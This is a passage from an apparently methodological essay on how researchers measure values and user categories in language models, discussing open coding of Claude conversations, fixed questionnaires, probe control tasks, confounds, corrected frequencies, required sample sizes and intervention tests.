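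Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in the replies, but say it may also be more accurate than another analyst because it may better understand the principles behind them. They add that their prompts did not identify the assistant as Claude, though the prompt that removed factual conversations did. They do not report comparing Claude's labels with those from another company's model. Such a comparison would help to decide between these possibilities.

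The wording of the instructions changed the results. In a second analysis, Claude listed only values that the assistant had stated explicitly, and ignored ordinary politeness and professionalism. "Helpfulness" fell from 23.4% of conversations to 2.5%, and "professionalism" from 22.9% to 0.9%. The wording also affected the results for users' values. The share of conversations with identified user values was 45% under the prompt for explicit values and 64% under the prompt about how Claude responded to users, which also counted strongly implied values.

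Open coding can also split one value between several labels. Among the explicitly stated values, "thoroughness" was the most common at 4.0%, followed by "intellectual honesty" at 2.6% and "honesty" at 2.0%. If the two honesty labels never occurred in the same conversation, together they would reach 4.6% and rank first. The hierarchy reduces this problem, but it depends on how another model grouped the labels. The labels are also all short English phrases, even for conversations in other languages.

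### The users' requests

A value can be common because many people ask for something that requires it. Anthropic's own comparison of its models suggests how large this effect can be:

| Claude's response to the user's values | Mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong resistance, all subjective conversations | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Strong resistance, creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
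| Strong support, all subjective conversations | 27.8% | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Strong support, creative writing | 40.2% | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| Strong support, software development | 12.5% | 15.6% | 10.2% |

Over all the conversations, Opus resisted users three or four times as often as the other models, but in creative writing it resisted them slightly less often than the others did. Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus is more "values-laden" even when the task is the same. That is true of its strong support in creative writing, but not of its resistance in creative writing or its strong support in software development. People used Opus for different work, so its overall figures partly reflect how people used it. Even the comparison within creative writing is rough, since users of different models may want different kinds of stories.

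### A value in the text and a value behind it

The study counts something as a value only if it appears to influence the reply. Huang and colleagues ran their prompts on a few conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, to show what the prompts produce. In one, a user who sells artificial food asked for shorter product titles, and the assistant slightly shortened a long description of a fake pudding cake. Claude listed the values as "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence".

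None of these labels is wrong, but the user had asked for a concise title, and a model that was only following the request would have written the same text. The prompt for explicitly stated values returned "none" for this conversation.

The reviewers had a similar problem with texts that Claude wrote on a user's behalf. If Claude writes a prayer, "religious devotion" guides the wording, but it is doubtful that Claude holds that value. Huang and colleagues count such cases because they fit the definition and because Claude's willingness to write something implies some acceptance of it. That acceptance is weak, since Claude will also write prayers for other religions. Huang and colleagues agree that nobody can fully determine the underlying values from conversations alone.

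The frequencies are still valuable evidence about habitual use, because they come from ordinary tasks in which nobody was testing Claude's values. They measure how often Claude's writing fits a label, and only an intervention could establish whether the value affected what Claude wrote.

### What turns up without a list

Using open coding, Huang and colleagues found values that a standard questionnaire would have missed. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all mentions, but few of the human frameworks they examined include analytical values such as "logical coherence". They also separated "patient autonomy" in health care from "learner autonomy" in education, which a questionnaire might have combined into one autonomy score.

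"Values in the Wild" also found rare values that nobody had intended, including "dominance" and "amorality". Most occurred in around 0.01% of conversations, or about 30 of the 308,210. A questionnaire with a few dozen items would be unlikely to include them, and a model would be unlikely to endorse them if it did. These values often clustered around particular tasks, which helped Anthropic find possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

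*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) reused much of the extraction prompt but had the model choose from a short, fixed list of values, including "honesty", "humor" and "privacy". This makes results easier to compare, but the model can no longer name values outside the list, such as "healthy boundaries".

### What fixed questions make possible

Researchers can give the same questionnaire to any model, even one that nobody has used yet. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test on these grounds, calling it "a consistent and tractable basis for large-scale comparison", but acknowledges that the test misses much of what a free answer would contain.

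Researchers can also repeat a question as often as they like. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) uses this to separate two kinds of instability in Political Compass scores:

total variance = average variance within each prompt + variance between the prompts' averages.

Suppose a model's economic scores are −4 and −6 in two attempts with one wording of the instructions, and −1 and −3 in two attempts with another. The variance within each wording is 1. The averages are −5 and −2, and the variance between them is 2.25, so the total variance is 3.25. Most of this model's instability comes from the wording rather than random variation between attempts. Conversation logs seldom allow this calculation, because few users ask the same question twice in slightly different words.

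Isolating the effect of the person asking is also harder with logs. Törnberg and Schimmel could change one sentence and leave everything else the same. Real conservatives and progressives probably ask about different subjects in different ways, so a difference between Claude's replies to them could have many causes. In Anthropic's study, privacy rules also meant that the researchers could normally compare only two attributes at a time, so they had to collect another 1.5 million conversations to study Claude's values, the user's values and the type of response together.

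Those rules also limit replication. Anthropic has released the list of values and their frequencies, but outsiders cannot relabel the conversations. They could instead run the published prompts on WildChat, with analysts from several companies. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic just analyzed 700,000 Claude conversations*, Saffron Huang said she hoped other AI companies would do similar research. Later work seems to have mostly reused the list of values. For example, *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reduced it to 48 values for classifying moral arguments, and warned that the list reflects conversations with a single model family.

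### Twelve models and 3,307 values

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches by using the values from real conversations to write fixed questions. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values from the list and had language models write requests that put the two values in conflict. In one, a user wants a board-meeting paragraph that promises a 50% saving from cloud computing, with no caveats.

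Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the same requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour) and scored every reply on it. Of about 300,000 distinct requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and the models from OpenAI and xAI efficiency.

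These differences cannot come from different users, because every model received the same requests. But random pairs of values produce conflicts that real users may rarely raise, so the results do not show how often the differences matter. Claude also still analyzed the replies from every company's models, and the comparison of priorities sorted their values into 26 groups derived from conversations with Claude. Researchers could address both problems by sending real requests from WildChat to all twelve models and having people and several companies' models label the replies independently.

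## How to test whether a category is in habitual use

Suppose a researcher suspects that a chat model sorts its users into beginners and experts and answers them differently. A successful probe or a correct answer on request would not show whether this distinction matters in ordinary conversations. To find out, the researcher could take these steps:

1. Define the category and list its rivals, meaning anything else that could produce the same results.
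2. Draw a random sample of conversations from the model's ordinary work.
3. Collect candidate detectors from both isolated probes and contextual methods.
4. Test the candidates on new data in which the category and its rivals come apart.
5. Estimate how often the category occurs.
6. Intervene to see whether the model's replies depend on it.

The category's definition should be precise enough for two people to agree on whether most conversations fit it, for example "the user lacks knowledge that a standard answer takes for granted". Rival explanations might include short messages, simple vocabulary and school subjects. Writing these down before seeing the results helps, because almost any result can be explained afterwards.

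A single-word probe can easily supply a candidate, such as the difference between a model's activations for "novice" and "expert". Open coding or a turn-averaged SAE might suggest that the model actually groups users by something else, such as whether they have already tried to solve the problem. Researchers should test both kinds of candidate in the same way, on conversations that were not used to find them.

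### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe has learned a category by itself instead of finding it in the model. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 labels. For the control task, they gave every distinct word one of the 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could reproduce them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then calculated

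selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units could memorise nearly all the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. ELMo's first layer looks slightly better at parts of speech, but Hewitt and Liang suggest this may be because individual words are easier to recognise there.

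Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives a word the same label everywhere, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb, so the best solution is a lookup table. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probing method scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it the least selective method in the comparison by that measure, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

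In a long text, a probe may also rely on an activation's position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly. Activations from earlier positions helped more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore gave each position its own random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control. For the beginner category, a researcher could shuffle the labels among conversations of the same length and topic.

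Abdelwahab and colleagues trained their ambition probe on randomised labels and tested it on the original ones, and accuracy fell to about 50%. This test does not measure memorisation, because the random labels contain no information about ambition and any probe trained on them would fail. In a more useful check, they compressed the activations so that the probe had 80 weights instead of 4,096. It still reached 80% accuracy at layer 15, compared with 91% for the full probe.

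### Accurate probes that measure a mixture

A probe can pass a control task and still respond to a rival. Imagine a probe for good service in restaurant reviews that gives 1 point for good service and 0.5 for good food:

| | Good food | Bad food |
|---|---|---|
| Good service | 1.5 | 1 |
| Bad service | 0.5 | 0 |

The probe scores every review with good service higher than every review with bad service. But changing only the opinion of the food moves the score by half a point.

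In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) measured this effect in two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. In the training reviews, the opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on pairs of reviews that differed only in their opinion of the food. Across Qwen2.5-7B probes with statistically equivalent accuracy, changing the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Swapping neutral words for synonyms, as a placebo, had little effect.

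The main cause was the training data. Whether a reviewer writes "I" has almost nothing to do with their opinion of a product, but probes picked up the use of "I" when Klein selected training reviews in which the two coincided. With balanced training data, the average effect of "I" mostly disappeared. So a training set for the beginner category should include beginners who write long messages and experts who write short ones.

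When balancing is impossible, it helps to choose the probe that does best on examples where the category and the rival disagree. For the restaurant reviews, this reduced the average shift in Qwen from 69% to 54%, with little loss of accuracy. Adding probes that first removed the directions associated with food to the candidates reduced it to 34%. These checks cover only rivals that somebody has thought of.

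### Changing the words and keeping the category

A good detector for beginners should respond to a user who writes "I'm new to this". It should also respond to someone who asks which shop sells the internet, who is probably a beginner but uses none of the usual words. It should not respond to a teacher who asks for a beginners' exercise, because the teacher uses those words without being a beginner. The backtracking test for sparse features changed the wording in both of these ways.

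Removing the obvious words is difficult. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) used 96 short scenes for eight emotions, with no emotion words or descriptions of inner states. Each emotion appeared in three topics, which helps to separate the emotion from the topic. Grief, for example, followed a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) expands this design to 480 items and reports that probes in six models separated emotional from neutral scenes perfectly, starting in the early layers.

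That may mean the remaining vocabulary was enough, since a story about grief can avoid the word and still mention coffins and funerals. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) averaged fixed word vectors such as GloVe over stories written by a language model that was told not to name the emotion or use synonyms. Like the averaged embeddings in the ambition experiment, these averages ignore word order. They still identified the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 11.2% for always choosing the most common emotion.

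A researcher should compare the probe with a baseline of averaged word vectors on the same texts. If the baseline does as well, word associations alone could explain the probe's score, although the model may still have a richer representation. Barenholtz found that language models often did better than the baseline, sometimes by a lot.

Testing a probe on texts that contain a category's typical words but don't belong to the category can reveal false positives. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced much of a toxicity probe's confidence to a few early-layer features for derogatory language. Such a probe might flag a news report that quotes an insult. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that some supposed reasoning features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" in texts that contained no reasoning.

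### Correcting the frequency

Once a detector has passed these tests, the researcher can run it on the random sample and count. The raw count will usually be wrong, because the detector misses some cases and flags others by mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases it catches, and its specificity is the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone. If both are known,

corrected frequency = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

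Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 8% of transcripts. The corrected frequency is

(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 4%.

Of 1,000 transcripts, 40 would involve a beginner, and the detector would catch 32 of them. It would also flag 48 of the other 960. So 60% of its flags would be wrong, even though the detector sounds quite accurate.

For a rare category, the estimate depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity. It falls to 2.7% if specificity is 94%, and to zero if specificity is 92%. Changing the sensitivity to 70% or 90% moves it only to 4.6% or 3.5%. To measure a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point, people would have to label about 1,800 transcripts without the category. Sampling error adds further uncertainty of about 2 points either way for 1,000 transcripts.

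The detector is often a language model, and its errors can be large. Klein used two models to filter edited reviews and checked them against human labels on 529 pairs. Together, the models kept only half of the edits that people had labeled correct and rejected 84% of the failed ones. These rates imply that they accepted about 44% of the pairs, although 83% were correct. (They also rejected some edits for awkward wording, which the human labels did not cover.) The formula would recover the 83%, but only because the error rates come from the same pairs. A detector's error rates may differ between coding questions and cover letters, so researchers should estimate them from human labels on a random part of the sample they are correcting.

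### How many conversations without a case

What if the detector finds nothing? If a category is present in 1% of contexts, the probability that n independent samples all miss it is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one case, this has to fall to 0.05 or below, so

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 samples. If the detector catches only 80% of cases and raises no false alarms, the chance of a detection in each sample is 0.8%, and the researcher needs 373. With a specificity of 95%, those 373 conversations would also produce about 18 false alarms, so somebody would have to read the flagged ones.

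Even with a perfect detector, finding no cases in 299 conversations is evidence only that the category occurs in less than about 1% of conversations. It could still occur in one in a thousand. In Anthropic's study, "dominance" occurred in around 0.01% of conversations. At that rate, a 95% chance of seeing even one case requires a sample of about 30,000 conversations.

The samples also have to be independent. Ten conversations from each of thirty users contain less information than 300 from different users. If conversations by the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the researcher needs roughly 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many conversations, or about 570 instead of 299. The researcher also can't use a sample of coding questions to show that a category is absent from relationship advice.

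### Changing the input and changing an activation

How often a category is present does not show how often it affects the reply. The most direct way to test its effect is to change the input and compare the replies. For example, a researcher could rewrite a beginner's message to sound like an expert's while keeping the question the same. The hiring experiments used paired résumés in this way. A difference shows that the reply depends on what changed in the text, whatever route the information takes through the model. Any rewording may alter a reply, so the test also needs placebo edits, which reword the message but leave the category unchanged.

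The researcher can instead leave the text unchanged and remove a direction from the activations, to test whether the reply depends on that particular direction. The matching control is to remove the same number of random directions, as Elazar and colleagues did and as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows why such controls matter. It broke a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B into sparse features and removed equal-sized sets of them. Removing features important to both the probe and the model's answers changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing features important only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

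A null result after an input edit may mean that the model does not use the category on these tasks. But the edit may also have left other clues in place, such as a mistake that only a beginner would make. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. In one of Klein's settings with balanced training data, changing the opinion of the food typically moved the service score by 7% net but 25% in absolute terms. If the output is only yes or no, the category may influence the model without changing the answer.

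An activation edit may have no effect only because the researcher chose the wrong direction, layer or token, or because the model stores the same information elsewhere. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Probes gave informative results on both models' activations, but changing a single direction had a strong effect in Chameleon-7B and no clear effect in BAGEL. If input edits change the replies but removing the direction does not, the model most likely uses the category through some other direction. If neither kind of edit has an effect in a large and varied sample, that is fairly good evidence that the model does not habitually use the category on those tasks.

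A positive result can also mislead. When Ma and colleagues amplified one supposed reasoning feature in Gemma 3 12B, the model's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. That is a large drop, though they describe the changes in this small experiment as minimal or negative. It might show only that a strong intervention along any direction damages the model, and they do not report a comparison with random directions.

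Even a well-controlled effect on a few chosen prompts is weak evidence of habitual use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends averaging the effect of an intervention over a defined set of inputs. Here, that set should be the random sample from ordinary tasks. Suppose 4% of conversations involve a beginner, and editing out the signs of inexperience changes the level of the explanation in 30% of those, while placebo edits change it in 5%. The category then affects the level of explanation in roughly 25% of conversations with beginners, or 1% of all conversations.

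### Which tokens to read

A conversation may contain thousands of tokens, and the probe has to combine their activations somehow. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, compared three ways of doing this with Llama-3.2-3B. Their probes first combine the tokens within each layer and then combine the layers. Direct pooling takes the average or the highest value of each number in the activations. A scoring gate learns which tokens deserve more weight:

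score of a token = tanh(w·h),

weight of a token = e^score ÷ sum of e^score over all tokens.

The third method, multi-head attention, is more flexible but adds about 35 million parameters, compared with about 100,000 for the gate. The table includes F1 scores on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot requests labeled for toxicity. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Method | ToxicChat (F1) | ToxicChat after training on other data (F1) | Movie reviews (accuracy) | Emotions (accuracy) |
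|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 73.5 | 53.3 | 94.1% | 69.2% |
| Scoring gate | 80.5 | 64.8 | 95.1% | 84.6% |
| Multi-head attention | 84.5 | 72.9 | 95.2% | 87.7% |

The choice of method made little difference for judging whether a movie review was positive, perhaps because reviewers express their opinion throughout, but it mattered a great deal for emotions and toxicity. All three methods did much worse on ToxicChat after training on a different dataset, so a detector's error rates on its own test set may not hold for new conversations.

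Meyoyan and Del Corro attribute the gains mainly to reading from the right places, not to the probes' extra capacity. This is plausible for the scoring gate, which is small. The attention probe has 35 million parameters, enough to memorise a great deal, so a control task would be a useful check.

The gate is also limited in how much weight it can give a single token. Because tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1, no token can have more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. If only one token in 100 matters, a plain average gives it 1% of the weight, and the gate can give it at most about 7%. If only one token in 1,000 matters, the gate can give it at most about 0.7%. The experiments don't establish how well these probes would work on long conversations, which the researchers mention as a limitation.

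Taking the highest probe score at any token would catch a brief cue, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, a conversation of 1,000 tokens would have a 63% chance of at least one. Averaging still suits lasting categories, but attention or the highest score works better for a category that may appear in only one sentence. The threshold should be set using whole conversations of realistic length.

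To find out whether a user's inexperience influenced a reply, the researcher should read the activations at the end of the user's message, before the reply begins. It also helps to check the probe early and late in conversations, because the direction for factual answers reversed in some of them.

### What contextual methods cost

Storing activations is one expense. For a conversation of 2,000 tokens in Llama-3-8B, keeping every layer and the embeddings takes

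2,000 tokens × 33 × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 0.54 gigabytes.

Storing the activations from ten thousand such conversations takes 5.4 terabytes, while one position in one layer of each takes only 82 megabytes. Running the probe takes little compute by comparison. Meyoyan and Del Corro found that their attention probe raised the average time per request from 26 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 100 milliseconds when a separate 7-billion-parameter safety model ran first.

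Labels usually take more effort. Abdelwahab and colleagues needed 360 to 600 manual labels per concept just to check the language model that labelled the rest, and the whole study took about 1,080 hours on one graphics processor. Interventions require at least one new model run per edit. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* therefore suggests using low-compute probes to decide which layers to intervene on.

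Real conversations also have more confounds. A researcher can match twenty isolated words for length and frequency, but beginners and experts who talk to a chatbot differ in much more than experience. Editing one detail of a real conversation holds most of these differences constant, but the edited message may be unlike anything a user would send, for example if it mixes an expert's vocabulary with a beginner's question.
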